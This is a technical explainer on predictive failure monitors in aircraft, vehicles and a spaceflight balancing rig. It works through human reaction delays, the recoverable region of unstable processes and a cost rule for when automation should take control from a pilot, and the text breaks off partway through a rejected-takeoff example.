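# Predictive monitors and human reaction time: when an early forecast justifies taking control

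## What the timing problem is

A predictive monitor watches a process and estimates whether a failure will occur within a stated time. Engineers have built or proposed such monitors for aircraft, cars, medical devices and robots. Most of these work under supervised control, meaning that a person operates or oversees the process and can intervene. A correct forecast helps that person only if enough time remains to act on it. The timing problem is to determine how much time remains, and whether the machine should act itself when there is too little.

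Wang, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Crash Prediction Using Deep Learning in a Disorienting Spaceflight Analog Balancing Task*, give a case with hard numbers. Blindfolded volunteers sat strapped into a motorised rig that falls away from its balance point like an inverted pendulum, and tried to steady it with a joystick. A deviation of 60 degrees counted as a crash. From recordings of these trials a neural network forecast crashes 800 milliseconds (ms) ahead, and Wang and colleagues assumed that a pilot needs about 400 ms to answer a warning with the joystick. That looks like 400 ms to spare. Yet by their calculation an immediate response could have prevented 80.7% of the crashes, and a response 400 ms later only 30.3%. (This is arithmetic on recorded data. None of the volunteers ever received a warning.)

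### From sensing to recovery

Several things have to happen between the first sign of trouble and a recovery, and each takes time:

1. Sensors measure the process. The network in the balancing study reads the last second of angle, speed and joystick position. The window slides forward continuously, so it costs a full second only after a restart.
2. The monitor computes a forecast, which took about 30 ms in the balancing study.
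3. An alarm sounds, lights up or vibrates.
4. The person notices it.
5. The person works out what is wrong and settles on an action.
6. A hand or a foot moves.
7. The vehicle responds: the brakes grip, or the wings come level.

Human response time runs from the start of the warning to the person's effective corrective action, so it covers the noticing, the deciding and the moving. Lead time runs from the forecast to the failure itself. The point of no return is the last moment at which some available action can still prevent the failure. The timing margin follows from these:

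timing margin = (time from forecast to point of no return) − (all delays before corrective action takes effect)

If the margin is negative, the warning comes too late, however accurate it was. In the balancing case, 800 ms less 30 ms for computing and 400 ms for the pilot leaves 370 ms. That remainder must also cover the rig's lag and the last stretch of the fall, when no joystick movement would help. If a crash becomes unavoidable 500 ms before the boundary, the margin is minus 130 ms, even if the rig responds instantly.

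The 800 ms is also the maximum warning time. Wang and colleagues labelled a stretch of data "crash" if a crash followed at any time within the next 800 ms, so a correct alarm can come much less than 800 ms before the crash.

### Why the lead time overstates the time available

Time to failure is easy to measure because the recording shows when the crash happened. Finding the point of no return requires knowing how the vehicle moves and what its controls can do. Wang and colleagues could estimate it because their laboratory had already measured the combinations of angle and speed from which nobody can recover. In about one crash in five, the vehicle was already beyond those limits 800 ms before the crash, so neither a pilot nor a machine could have used the forecast to prevent it.

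*Driver Perception–Brake Response in Stopping Sight Distance Situations* describes how highway designers handle the same problem: the sight distance a road must offer is the distance the car covers while the driver reacts plus the distance it needs to brake. In an invented example, a car travels at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) and can slow by 7.5 metres per second each second. It needs 60 metres to stop, and without braking it covers those 60 metres in 2 seconds. A warning 3 seconds before impact therefore leaves the driver 1 second to start braking. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds still hits the obstacle, but at 15 metres per second instead of 30. Late action can therefore be worth a lot even when it doesn't prevent the crash, and a count of prevented crashes doesn't include that benefit. The point of no return also depends on the actions available, since a driver who can no longer stop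 may still be able to swerve.

According to *Data-driven flight path monitoring technique using recurrent neural network*, pilots have to recognise the first, incipient phase of an aircraft spin to have a chance of recovery. The paper therefore concentrates its forecasts on the first 6 seconds. A forecast of when the aircraft will hit the ground would be of little use to pilots, because they need to recognise the spin much earlier.

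### How long people take

Visual Expert, a human-factors website, divides a response into mental processing, movement and the time the device takes to engage. The site calls "perception time", a common term for all the mental stages together, a misnomer because selecting a response is a decision. A louder alarm may help a pilot notice a problem sooner, but it won't help the pilot decide which way to push. Complex movements take longer, though practice shortens them. High arousal, which an emergency may well produce, speeds up large movements but impairs fine ones.

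People react fastest in simple reactions, where they know the signal and have only one possible response. Wang and colleagues use 250 ms for a simple reaction and 400 ms for a more complex cue that calls for a joystick movement. Both figures come from earlier research, not from the disoriented volunteers in the rig.

An estimate of 400 ms may be optimistic. In *Prediction of Pilot's Reaction Time Based on EEG Signals* (Binias, Myszor and colleagues, 2020), 19 people sat in a flight simulator for two hours with the autopilot on. Every few minutes a grey box covered three quarters of the main screen, and they had to press a button as fast as they could, moving only a finger. The task required no decision, and the participants knew the box would keep coming back. Even so, their individual median reaction times ranged from 0.41 to 1.20 seconds, all above 400 ms. Eight of them had at least one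 response slower than 1.5 seconds, and the slowest single response took 3.28 seconds. A monitor designed around the average response would have given these people too little time when they reacted slowly, which is presumably when a monitor is most needed.

Braking takes longer because the driver has to move a foot. *A farewell to brake reaction times* (Markkula et al., 2016) lists age, cognitive load, urgency and warnings among the things that change the result, and points to Green's much-cited 2000 review, which identified expectancy as the major factor. Green estimates that a driver takes 0.70 to 0.75 seconds when they know when and where the signal will come, about 1.25 seconds for a common but unexpected signal such as the brake lights of the car ahead, and roughly 1.5 seconds, twice as long as for an expected signal, for a surprise such as an object moving suddenly into the car's path.

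One objection to these averages is that they pool situations of very different urgency. Drivers who are close to the stop line when the light turns yellow respond in a median of less than 1.0 second, compared with the 1.25 seconds for an unexpected signal. People react faster when they can see the urgency. They may not respond as quickly to a predictive alarm, since it comes before the danger is obvious.

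### What surprise does to trained people

Surprise can impair airline pilots' responses even to emergencies they have rehearsed. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's news release *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) describes a test of this by Steve Casner, a psychologist at NASA's Ames Research Center, with the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams. Eighteen active Boeing 747 pilots faced emergencies in a simulator. All eighteen responded correctly when the emergencies matched the training drills, but they frequently struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies came up in a form the drills had not covered. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle, and surprise effects in the aviation context* lists the events as an aerodynamic stall, low-level wind shear and an engine failure on take-off, and reports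 that the pilots were also slower to respond when the event surprised them.

These pilots knew the procedures but, according to Geven, their drills never let them practise recognising an emergency in its different forms. Landman (2017) calls the mental work involved "reframing", in which the pilot has to give up one picture of the situation and build another. This can take deliberate reasoning, and stress easily disrupts it. A pilot may end up confused, or settle on a new picture that is also wrong.

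Casner's results could reflect surprise, startle or both. Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two in *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*. Startle is the physical and emotional jolt from something abrupt, intense and possibly threatening. Surprise is the reaction to an event that doesn't fit expectations. In a motion simulator, 26 professional pilots flew eight short scenarios while listening to spoken digits, and clicked a thumb button once for odd digits and twice for even ones. Answers were 49 ms slower for each extra point on a five-point startle scale, a difference of about 200 ms between the lowest and highest ratings. Surprise had no significant effect of its own. An engine failure slowed answers by 257 ms compared with a normal take-off, on top of any effect of startle.

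Those numbers are small compared with Green's, but they measure something else. The pilots were instructed to put flying before the digit task, so the delay shows how much attention the event took up, not how late they reached for the controls.

In one scenario, a simulated bird strike set off a continuous false stall warning, including a shaking control column, in an aircraft that was flying normally. The pilots' performance on the digit task suffered about as much as in the scenarios where they had to struggle to control the aircraft. A false alarm can evidently take up a pilot's attention even when no action is needed.

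How long the effect lasts is less clear. An article from the Flight Safety Foundation reports that a strong startle can impair cognition for up to 30 seconds, but the researcher it quotes took that figure from other people's work. Chen and colleagues found slower answers throughout the 28 seconds they measured after an engine failure, but the pilots were hand-flying a crippled aircraft the whole time, which could alone explain the slower answers. After a startling lightning strike that required no action, the effect faded quickly. The 30-second figure is best treated as a worst case.

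### Pilots who don't know which way is up

The volunteers in the balancing rig were confused about their own orientation, which none of the experiments on reaction and surprise set out to cause. Pilots experience the same confusion during spatial disorientation, the failure to correctly perceive the aircraft's attitude, position or motion. Dixon, Clark and Endsley (2026), in *Findings from interviews with pilots on spatial disorientation*, interviewed 13 pilots who could recall at least one such episode and had a median of 6,000 flight hours.

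Their accounts follow a common order. The disorientation typically goes unrecognised for 1 to 15 seconds if the pilot checks the instruments regularly, though a few pilots remembered it lasting minutes. When something feels wrong, the pilot looks at the instruments almost immediately. The pilot then works out what the aircraft is really doing, which takes seconds to tens of seconds (one pilot put most events at 5 to 30 seconds). Any control response takes seconds more. The false sensation can last for minutes after the aircraft is back under control.

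In all of these accounts, the pilots analyzed the situation before moving the controls. Training and experience teach pilots to distrust their bodily sensations and look first, because sometimes the aircraft is flying correctly and only the pilot's perception is wrong. An instant correction would then create a problem. The 400 ms joystick response in the balancing calculation is close to the opposite of this learned behavior.

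The estimates are rough because they rely on memory, and nobody can directly time a period they didn't notice. Only two pilots gave estimates for the control response. All 13 pilots survived, so the sample excludes fatal episodes, which matter most. The pilots also had no predictive alarm. A good one could shorten the unrecognised phase, and perhaps some of the analysis as well if it also indicated a direction. But even if the analysis took only 2 seconds, the fast end of what the pilots described, it would still last two and a half times as long as the 800 ms forecast.

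### What a monitor can do with a forecast

The choice of action decides which of these delays still count.

- Warn. A warning leaves the action to the person, so the full human response time comes off the margin.
- Advise a specific action, such as "roll left". This takes over part of the deciding. The person still has to notice, believe the advice and move.
- Limit a command. The machine refuses or trims an input that would make things worse; in the balancing rig it could ignore a push toward the nearer boundary. No human delay applies, but a limit can't rescue a person who does nothing.
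- Take over. The machine's command replaces the person's. Computing time and vehicle lag remain.
- Pause the process and wait for the person. This buys as much time as anyone needs, provided that standing still is safe. A robot arm can often stop. An aircraft can't.

Limiting a command and taking over are both overrides. An override when no failure would have occurred is a false intervention.

Existing standards name most of these options but give little guidance on when to use each. Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements*, sorted 361 requirements for human-robot teams from 14 standards, reports and papers. Under one requirement, from a NASA standard, a robot that exceeds its safety threshold should either take protective action, such as an avoidance manoeuvre or a stop, or ask the operator to take control safely. The requirement doesn't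 specify how to choose between the two, which is the hard part. A requirement from the US Federal Aviation Administration comes closer. Under it, early warnings of an automation failure should use estimates of the time the user needs to adjust, which amounts to asking for a timing margin.

Of the nine pilots in Dixon and colleagues' interviews who had used an autopilot, seven suggested, without being asked, a "straight-and-level" mode that the pilot switches on by hand. This mode is simple and predictable, and it leaves the pilot in charge. But it does little for pilots who don't realise in time that they need it. Dixon and colleagues cite an estimate that 85% of accidents from disorientation involve pilots who recognised it too late or not at all.

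### Counting right and wrong alarms

How readily a monitor should act depends on how often it misses failures and how often it raises false alarms. Recall is the share of real failures (or of the data samples preceding them) that the monitor flags. Precision is the share of its alarms that precede a real failure. The counts below are invented, but they match the 95% recall and roughly 50% precision that Wang and colleagues report at 800 ms.

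| 10,000 data samples | Crash followed | No crash followed |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor raised an alarm | 95 | 95 |
| Monitor stayed silent | 5 | 9,805 |

Recall is 95 out of 100, or 95%. Precision is 95 out of 190, or 50%. Half of the alarms are false even though the monitor flags fewer than 1% of the harmless samples, because harmless samples outnumber dangerous ones by 99 to 1. Lowering the alarm threshold catches some of the five missed samples but also causes more false alarms.

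Wang and colleagues deliberately set recall high, reasoning that a missed crash may kill while a false alarm only puts the pilot on alert. They concede that too many false alarms could make the pilot lose trust in the system. The pilots whom Dixon and colleagues interviewed gave that risk far more weight. All ten who commented on detection performance considered false alarms the most damaging fault such a system could have. The one with the most flight hours called an invalid warning "worse than useless" because people start to ignore or disable the system. The argument for high recall is even weaker when the system can override the pilot, because each false alarm then takes control from a pilot who was doing fine.

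Precision per sample can also differ from precision per alarm. The samples in the balancing study are overlapping one-second windows, so a single dangerous swing can produce a burst of flagged samples, which a pilot would experience as one alarm. If precision is 50% per sample, the share of alarms that are false could be higher or lower than half, and finding it requires counting alarms instead of samples.

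## How a delay uses up an early warning

In an unstable process, each tenth of a second of delay adds more error than the one before, although the timing margin subtracts every tenth equally. A broomstick standing on a fingertip is unstable because any lean makes it lean further, and it falls faster the further it leans. A later correction has more lean to undo, and beyond a certain lean no correction is strong enough. How long a person can safely wait depends on how fast the error grows, how strong the controls are, and how large the error already is when the wait begins.

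### The part of an error that grows

For small angles, an inverted pendulum obeys

x'' = a²x + u

Here x is the angle from the balance point, x' the speed and x'' the acceleration. The term a²x is the push away from balance, which grows with the angle, and u is the corrective acceleration from the joystick. The constant a, in units of 1/second, sets how fast the pendulum topples.

Angle alone is a poor measure of danger, since a chair that leans a long way may already be swinging back. The useful quantity combines angle and speed:

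z = x + x'/a

Its rate of change follows from the first equation:

z' = x' + x''/a = x' + ax + u/a = az + u/a

If nobody corrects, u is zero and z grows as e^(at). (The opposite combination, x − x'/a, dies away at the same rate, so nobody needs to worry about it.)

Wang and colleagues' balancing rig accelerates away from balance at 600 degrees/s² times the sine of the angle. For small angles, the sine roughly equals the angle in radians, so a² is 600 × π/180, or 10.47, and a is about 3.24 per second. A chair standing still at 20 degrees has a z of 20. A chair at the balance point moving outward at 65 degrees per second has the same z and is in as much danger of falling. A chair at 20 degrees moving inward at 65 degrees per second has a z close to zero and will drift back to balance more or less by itself.

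Roboticists and gait researchers use the same combination. *Dynamic Walking* (2020) credits Pratt and Hof with introducing it independently. Pratt called it the "capture point", the spot on the ground where a walking robot must step to come to rest, and Hof called it the "extrapolated centre of mass". Studies of human walking measure the distance from this point to the edge of the foot's support. In *Effects of experimentally induced cervical spine mobility alteration on the postural organisation*, for example, a negative distance means the walker needs a further correction, such as an extra step to the side.

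### The recoverable region

Suppose the pilot now pushes as hard as the controls allow in the right direction, so that u is −u_max. The equation for z becomes

z' = a(z − u_max/a²)

Full correction shrinks z and brings the chair back only if z is below z_max = u_max/a². Above this limit, which is the point of no return for this process, z keeps growing. The states with |z| below z_max make up the recoverable region.

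During a delay, z grows as e^(at). Setting the grown value equal to the limit and solving for the time gives the longest tolerable delay:

longest tolerable delay = (1/a) ln(z_max/|z|)

In the rig, with a at 3.24 per second, errors double every 0.21 seconds and grow about 3.6-fold in 400 ms.

| State when the delay starts, as a share of the recoverable limit | Longest tolerable delay |
|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.21 s |
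| 1/4 | 0.43 s |
| 1/8 | 0.64 s |
| 1/16 | 0.86 s |

If the forecast comes when the error is at a quarter of the limit, a pilot who needs 400 ms to react, plus 30 ms for the computer, takes control just as the error reaches the limit. The slowest participant in Binias and colleagues' button-pressing test had a median reaction time of 1.20 seconds. An error in the rig would grow almost 50-fold in that time, so this person would need the warning when the error was at about 2% of the limit.

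Every extra 0.21 seconds of human delay halves the deviation at which the monitor must give its warning. A monitor for slow responders must therefore warn about tiny deviations. These are also common in ordinary balancing that ends well, so they would cause many of its false alarms.

Doubling u_max doubles the recoverable limit but adds only one doubling time to the tolerable delay, 0.21 seconds in the rig. Halving *a* extends the delay much more, because it doubles the tolerable delay for any given ratio and, with the same controls, also makes the limit four times as large.

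### Where the simple model goes wrong

The formula is a small-angle approximation, but the rig's crash boundary is at 60 degrees. Vimal, DiZio and colleagues (2026), in *Super-additive multi-dimensional self-balancing deficit*, describe a later set-up of the same rig that can be used to check it. They calibrated the joystick so that full deflection just holds the chair still at the crash boundary, which was 53 degrees in their study. The linear formula puts the limit for that joystick at about 46 degrees, which is 7 degrees too low because the true toppling force rises more slowly than the angle.

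The rig also limits acceleration for safety and comfort. Wang and colleagues give the cap as 180 degrees/s², which the pendulum term alone reaches near 17 degrees. Beyond that angle, an uncorrected chair still speeds up, but no longer exponentially. A chair released at 30 degrees takes 0.58 seconds to reach 60 with the cap, compared with 0.41 seconds in the linear model. However, if the cap also applies to the joystick's push, it weakens the corrections and shrinks the recoverable region.

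Published descriptions of the cap differ. Wang and colleagues report limits of 180 degrees/s² on acceleration and 300 degrees/s on speed, while Vimal and colleagues report 300 degrees/s² and 180 degrees/s. Either the laboratory changed the settings or one paper swapped the numbers. With the higher acceleration limit, the exponential phase would last until 30 degrees. The delays in the table are rough values for small deviations, and Wang and colleagues were right to count preventable crashes using measured limits instead of this formula.

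### When every correction is late

So far we have assumed a single delay followed by a perfect correction. But someone balancing a chair or a stick makes many corrections, each responding to a state that has already changed.

Delay sets a limit on stick balancing that no skill can overcome. In *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, Leong and Doyle (2016) treat the person as a feedback loop and show that, in the worst case, the loop amplifies small errors in what the person sees by at least e^(aτ), where a is the stick's own growth rate and τ is the total delay from seeing to acting. Any controller that keeps the stick up must have a closed-loop response of exactly 1 at the growth rate a. The delay multiplies the response at that rate by e^(−aτ), so the remaining factor must equal e^(aτ). A standard theorem then guarantees that the response reaches at least e^(aτ) at some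 frequency of wobble. This result doesn't depend on how the controller works, so it applies equally to a novice, an expert and a computer with the same delay.

Leong and Doyle use 0.3 seconds as a typical delay for visual balancing. With that delay, the minimum amplification is about 2.6 for a stick with an effective length of 1 metre (about 1.5 metres of actual stick) and about 6.7 for one a quarter as long. Anyone can check the direction of this result with a telescopic pointer, which is harder to balance when it is shorter. If the stick hangs down instead, it is no longer unstable and this minimum disappears.

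Where the person looks matters as well as the delay. If they look halfway up the 1-metre stick, with the tip out of view, the minimum rises roughly six-fold. A monitor or pilot with a poor view of the process is in a similar position, and a faster response won't fully make up for the poor view.

*In a visual inverted pendulum balancing task avoiding impending falls gets harder* (Park, Bakshi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on how small delays affect people. Thirty younger and 26 older adults used a joystick to balance a pendulum on a screen in 30-second trials. The pendulum was slower than the rig, with a constant of 171.9 degrees/s², so a is 1.73 per second and errors double every 0.40 seconds. In some trials the software delayed the joystick command by 30 or 60 ms. Sixty milliseconds is roughly the highest published estimate of how much ageing slows this kind of response.

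Both delays significantly increased the number of falls. A single 60 ms delay lets an error in this pendulum grow by only 11%, but the delay affected every correction the participants made.

The same experiment shows that the formula describes an ideal controller. Park and colleagues also doubled the strength of the joystick in half the trials. In theory this makes more states recoverable, but people fell more often, probably because they overshot. In earlier tuning, the laboratory had found that too weak a joystick can't save the pendulum near the boundary and too strong a one causes oscillations. The tolerable delay in the table is therefore an upper limit for human pilots, and the true figure is likely lower.

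### What advance notice buys

Advance notice can cancel a delay if it lets the person prepare the response before the trouble arrives. The clearest account comes from Nakahira, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity-enabled sweet spots in layered architectures and speed-accuracy trade-offs in sensorimotor control*, who studied steering with mountain biking in mind. They define the total delay as

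T = (signalling delay) + (other internal delays) − (advance warning)

and prove that the worst-case steering error, relative to the size of the disturbance, is at least

max(0, T) + 1/(2^R − 1)

where R is the number of bits per time step that the control loop can carry. The first term is the price of being late and the second is the price of being imprecise. With 3 bits and a total delay of 4 steps, the error is at least 4.14 times the disturbance. Four more steps of warning bring that down to 0.14. Ten more steps also give 0.14, because the response is already on time and only precision is left to improve. Extra warning can still help indirectly, by making room for a slower but more precise response.

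In the experiment, four participants turned a steering wheel to keep a cursor on a winding trail that scrolled down a screen. Nakahira and colleagues varied the added delay from −0.8 to +0.4 seconds in steps of 0.2. They created the negative delays by showing more of the trail ahead, and the positive ones by making the cursor respond late to the wheel. In a second set of trials they limited the steering's resolution to between 1 and 7 bits, and in a third they combined this limit with the added delays. Each setting lasted 30 seconds, and they discarded data from the first 10 to let people adjust.

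The combined error was about the sum of the two separate errors, after subtracting the error that participants made anyway. This fits the formula, but four people are a small sample, and saying that the errors add is a weaker claim than giving the exact size of the bound.

A companion experiment added bumps, which the wheel's motor produced without warning. The error with bumps and bends together didn't differ significantly from the sum of the errors with each alone, and the two correlated at 0.57. With so few participants, the lack of a significant difference is only weak evidence that the errors add. The distinction between bends and bumps still matters for monitors, because a forecast offsets delay only for the disturbances it predicts.

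These results may not apply directly to the balancing rig, because errors in the steering task add up but do not cause further error. If the trail moves sideways at 5 centimetres per second and the response is 0.4 seconds late, the cursor ends up 2 centimetres off, and doubling the delay doubles the error. In the rig, doubling a 400 ms delay raises the growth in error from 3.6-fold to about 13-fold. Nakahira and colleagues also expect delay to behave differently in unstable systems.

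Participants who looked ahead could also see which way the trail would bend and when, whereas a crash alarm only warns the pilot that a crash is likely soon. By then, the error is often already growing.

If a warning does specify the coming disturbance, the two results combine to give a growth during the delay of e^(a·max(0,T)). Suppose a known push will send the rig to a quarter of its limit, and the pilot needs 0.6 seconds to respond. Without warning, the pilot is too late, because the correction must start within 0.43 seconds of the push. A warning 0.2 seconds before the push cuts the net delay to 0.4 seconds, which is just short enough. With 0.6 seconds of warning, the correction can start as the push arrives.

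People already offset some of their own delay by predicting what their movements will do. *A control engineering perspective on the advantages of efference copies* puts the human delay from vision to arm movement at about 160 ms, while top table tennis players complete some strokes in under 200 ms. Visual feedback alone could hardly guide such a stroke. But these predictions require a reasonably correct idea of the present state, which a disoriented pilot lacks.

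The nervous system also divides the work between fast and slow loops. When the head moves, a reflex from the inner ear turns the eyes with a delay of about 10 ms, whereas following a moving object by sight has a delay of about 100 ms. A hand waved in front of a still head therefore blurs at one or two cycles per second, but if the head shakes instead, the hand stays sharp up to much higher speeds. Nakahira and colleagues suggest that engineers can use the same arrangement, with a quick, crude reflex that gives the slower planning system more time.

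### Slow and stable processes

A 400 ms delay can be ruinous or irrelevant, depending on a. The figures below come from the formula for small deviations, and the last row is invented.

| Process | a (per second) | Time for an error to double | Growth in 400 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 cm pole balanced on a fingertip | 5.1 | 0.14 s | 7.8-fold |
| Balancing rig | 3.24 | 0.21 s | 3.6-fold |
| On-screen pendulum | 1.73 | 0.40 s | 2.0-fold |
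| Process that worsens over minutes | 0.0012 | 10 minutes | 0.05% |

In the last case, a person could read the alarm, ask a colleague and still respond in time. Dangerous changes in blood sugar or blood pressure, for instance, usually leave minutes to respond. But if a problem doubles every 10 minutes and the remedy needs 20 minutes to work, the problem quadruples before the remedy works, about as much as the rig's error grows in 430 ms. The growth depends on the product of a and the whole delay.

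Many processes have no exponential growth. A car approaching an obstacle at 30 metres per second loses 12 metres of room to stop with every 400 ms of delay, however long the driver has already waited. The delay can still cause a crash, but the loss per millisecond stays the same. In a stable process, such as a hanging pendulum with some friction, a deviation dies out by itself, so a late response may do no harm.

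### Actions nobody has taken yet

All of these calculations assume that the person does nothing during the delay. Real pilots keep moving the joystick, sometimes the wrong way. If the push goes the wrong way at a share f of full strength, and the state starts at a share r of the recoverable limit, the time left becomes

(1/a) ln((1 + f)/(r + f))

When the rig is already a quarter of the way to its limit, a half-strength push in the wrong direction cuts the tolerable delay from 0.43 to 0.21 seconds. In the linear model, a full-strength push in the wrong direction crosses the limit in 0.21 seconds even from perfect balance. The real rig would take longer because its acceleration is capped.

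Such pushes are common. Vimal and colleagues put them at about 10% of joystick commands in the rig's earlier studies, and Park and colleagues cite about 20% for the on-screen pendulum. They are also hard to predict. Wang and colleagues traced many of the crashes their network missed to wrong pushes made after the one second of data it had used. At the moment of the forecast, the chair was close to balance and nothing in its motion pointed to a crash, so more accurate sensors would not have helped.

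The further ahead a monitor forecasts, the more it has to predict the person instead of the machine. In *Pole balancing on the fingertip*, Debnath, Chang and colleagues trained a network on simulated falls of a 56 cm pole and refined it on recordings of two novices. They report that it correctly forecast 60–70% of real falls up to 2.35 seconds ahead. An uncorrected lean would grow about 170,000-fold in that time, so one that reached 20 degrees would have started at about a ten-thousandth of a degree, far too small to forecast from. If the network really can forecast falls that early, it must be detecting something in how the person balances, perhaps a hand drifting toward the end of its reach.

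The evidence for such early forecasts is thin. Debnath and colleagues balanced their data so that about half the windows preceded a fall, and guessing would therefore be right about half the time. They also acknowledge that recall on the human recordings stayed low.

A warning also changes the behaviour that the forecast depends on. The monitor was trained on data from people who received no alarms, and a pilot who hears one may push harder, freeze or correct in the wrong direction. An override removes the uncertainty about the pilot's reaction while it lasts, because the machine issues the commands and the monitor mostly has to forecast how the vehicle will respond.

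## When the machine should act instead of warning

An override avoids the delay of human reaction but risks a false intervention. Whether it is justified depends mostly on how often the forecast is right and how much harm a false intervention does compared with the failure it was meant to prevent.

### The expected cost of each choice

Suppose the monitor has just raised an alarm. Let p be the probability that the forecast is right and L the loss from a failure. The machine's action prevents a share s_m of failures, and a warned person prevents a share s_h. A false warning causes a loss of w, and a false intervention causes a loss of w + c.

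| | Failure is coming (probability p) | No failure is coming (probability 1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Warn | (1 − s_h)L | w |
| Override | (1 − s_m)L | w + c |

Weight each column by its probability, subtract one row from the other, and w drops out. Override has the lower expected cost when

p(s_m − s_h)L > (1 − p)c

The left side is the extra loss the machine prevents by acting faster, and the right side is the loss caused by taking control unnecessarily.

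For example, the calculation from the balancing rig gives an s_m of 0.807 for an immediate response and an s_h of 0.303 for one 400 ms later. If p is 0.54, in line with the network's precision of roughly 50%, the left side is 0.54 × 0.504 × L, or 0.272L, and the right side is 0.46c. Overriding is better as long as c is below about 0.59L, so the machine should act even if a false intervention would do slightly more than half as much damage as a crash.

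At p = 0.01, the limit on c falls to about L/200. So a machine that takes control is worse than a warning if more than about 1 in 200 of its false takeovers cause the failure they were meant to prevent, even if its other mistakes do no harm.

These numbers rest on generous assumptions:

- The machine acts instantly and correctly, which nobody has tested in the rig.
- Precision per data sample stands in for precision per alarm.
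- The two shares apply equally to every crash the monitor flags.
- A correct takeover costs nothing beyond a correct warning, and every false one costs the same.

Under this rule, the machine's speed matters less when the pilot has more time to react. If the pilot had enough time to avert 75% of the crashes, the machine's advantage would shrink from 50 percentage points to 6, and at p = 0.54 the limit on c would drop from 0.59L to about L/15. For a process that worsens over minutes, s_h can be so close to s_m that taking control is justified only if a false intervention would do very little harm.

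### Rare failures and false alarms

A monitor can have excellent detection figures and still have a very low p. Take 100,000 windows of data, one in 1,000 of which precedes a failure. The monitor flags 95% of the dangerous windows and 1% of the harmless ones. That gives 95 correct alarms out of 100 dangerous windows, and 999 false alarms out of 99,900 harmless ones. By Bayes' rule,

p = (0.95 × 0.001) / (0.95 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) = 0.087

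so an alarm is correct about 9% of the time. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba drew attention to this base-rate problem for collision warnings in 1997. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, cite them for the point that rare hazards drive up the share of false alarms whenever designers also insist on few misses. In some air traffic control systems that predict conflicts between aircraft, they add, well over half of the alarms may be false.

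At p = 0.087, override is better than warning only if c is below about L/21. The machine would avert 48 more failures than the warned person but would wrongly take control 999 times, or about 21 times per extra failure averted. Raising p back to 0.54 with the same detection rate would require cutting false alarms from 1% of harmless windows to 0.08%. Crashes are also far more common in the balancing rig than in routine flight, so the network's alarms would be right much less often in an aircraft, and the 0.59L limit shouldn't be applied there.

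Lowering the alarm threshold produces more false warnings, and people come to trust the monitor's silence more and act on its alarms less, which Wickens and Colcombe call high reliance and low compliance. In the cost rule, low compliance means a smaller s_h. If people ignored the warnings altogether, the limit on c in this example would rise from L/21 to about L/13. It would be better to get rid of the false alarms than to let the machine act because of that higher limit, since a machine acting on the same forecasts would turn the false alarms into false interventions.

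### Kuchar's curves and the value of waiting

So far p has been a fixed number, but a designer can change it by choosing when to alert. Kuchar (1997), in *Collision alerting system evaluation methodology for ground vehicles*, evaluates that choice with System Operating Characteristic curves. In the version in lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, the horizontal axis is the probability of a false alarm and the vertical axis is the probability of a successful alert. Each position of the alert threshold gives one point on the curve. The analyst finds that point by simulating what happens with the alert, to see whether the evasion works, and without it, to see whether the alert was needed. An early threshold leaves time to prevent nearly every collision but raises many unnecessary alerts, while a late one raises few unnecessary alerts but often fails to prevent the collision. An ideal system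 would be in the top left corner, with every alert successful and none false.

Kuchar's detection curve counts a correct alarm as a failure if it comes too late to help, because his models include the vehicle's motion and the driver's response along with the sensors. An ordinary detection curve would count the same alarm as a success. When he applied the method to a simplified rear-end collision alert, uncertainty about the driver's response time was the key factor in performance, and expected sensor errors made no significant difference.

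Variation in drivers' reaction times causes false alarms. Suppose the typical driver starts braking 1 second after an alert, and the slowest in a hundred takes 2.5 seconds. To protect the slowest, the alert has to come 1.5 seconds earlier than the typical driver needs. Many dangerous situations resolve themselves in those 1.5 seconds, because the car ahead speeds up or the driver was about to brake anyway, and each of these becomes a false alarm. An automatic brake with a constant delay of 0.2 seconds can wait out that time and act on better evidence.

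The machine has much less time to wait on the balancing rig. If it waited 400 ms after the first forecast before taking control, it would do no better than the warned pilot.

Three systems for aircraft on parallel approaches show different ways of setting the threshold. Winder and Kuchar (2000), in *Generalized Philosophy of Alerting with Applications for Parallel Approach Collision Prevention*, compare them:

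- The Precision Runway Monitor alerts air traffic controllers when an aircraft strays into a forbidden strip between the two approach paths, whether or not it threatens anyone.
- A NASA design projects the aircraft's paths forward and alerts when it predicts a near collision within a set time.
- A design from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) simulates the escape manoeuvre, a climbing turn, against many possible paths of the other aircraft. It defers the alert for as long as the chance of a collision during the escape stays below 0.001.

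The MIT design comes closest to tracking the timing margin, since it alerts when the escape maneuver is about to become unsafe. In *A Probability-Based Alerting Logic for Aircraft on Parallel Approach*, Carpenter and Kuchar set its limit at one accident per 1,000 blunders that trigger an alert, a level they took from estimates for the Precision Runway Monitor. But their simulations had the endangered aircraft fly a perfect escape from its current state. A pilot who hesitates would start the turn from a worse state, and the rate of one in 1,000 would no longer hold.

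Deferring is also useful because the monitor can decide again a moment later. Winder and Kuchar's *Hazard Avoidance Alerting with Markov Decision Processes* describes a method that decides at each step whether to alert now, taking into account later opportunities to alert. The rule above leaves out those opportunities because it compares a warning with an override at only one instant. It can therefore favour an immediate override when waiting half a second would have been better than either.

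Measuring p after a system goes into service is hard because, as Winder and Kuchar note, nobody can observe what would have happened without the alert once the pilot has turned away. The same is true of overrides, so the manufacturer's estimate of false interventions will depend partly on a model of what the person would have done.

### The rejected takeoff

Whether a person or a machine should act can change within a few seconds during a single event. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) shows this for an engine failure during the takeoff roll. Pilots abort if the failure happens below a speed called V1, which depends on the aircraft's weight, the runway and the weather. From V1 on, they take off and make an emergency landing. Near V1, a pilot has only 1 or 2 seconds to recognise the alert, analyse the situation, decide whether to stop and begin to pull back the throttles.

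Inagaki calculated the expected loss of each decision, given that an engine-failure alert has sounded. In his model the sensor can give a false alert, and the pilot can misread the situation or be unable to tell whether the alert is true, since a burst tyre or a bird strike can produce similar symptoms. Wrong and late decisions carry costs that vary with the situation. He found that:

- well below V1, the pilot should have authority;
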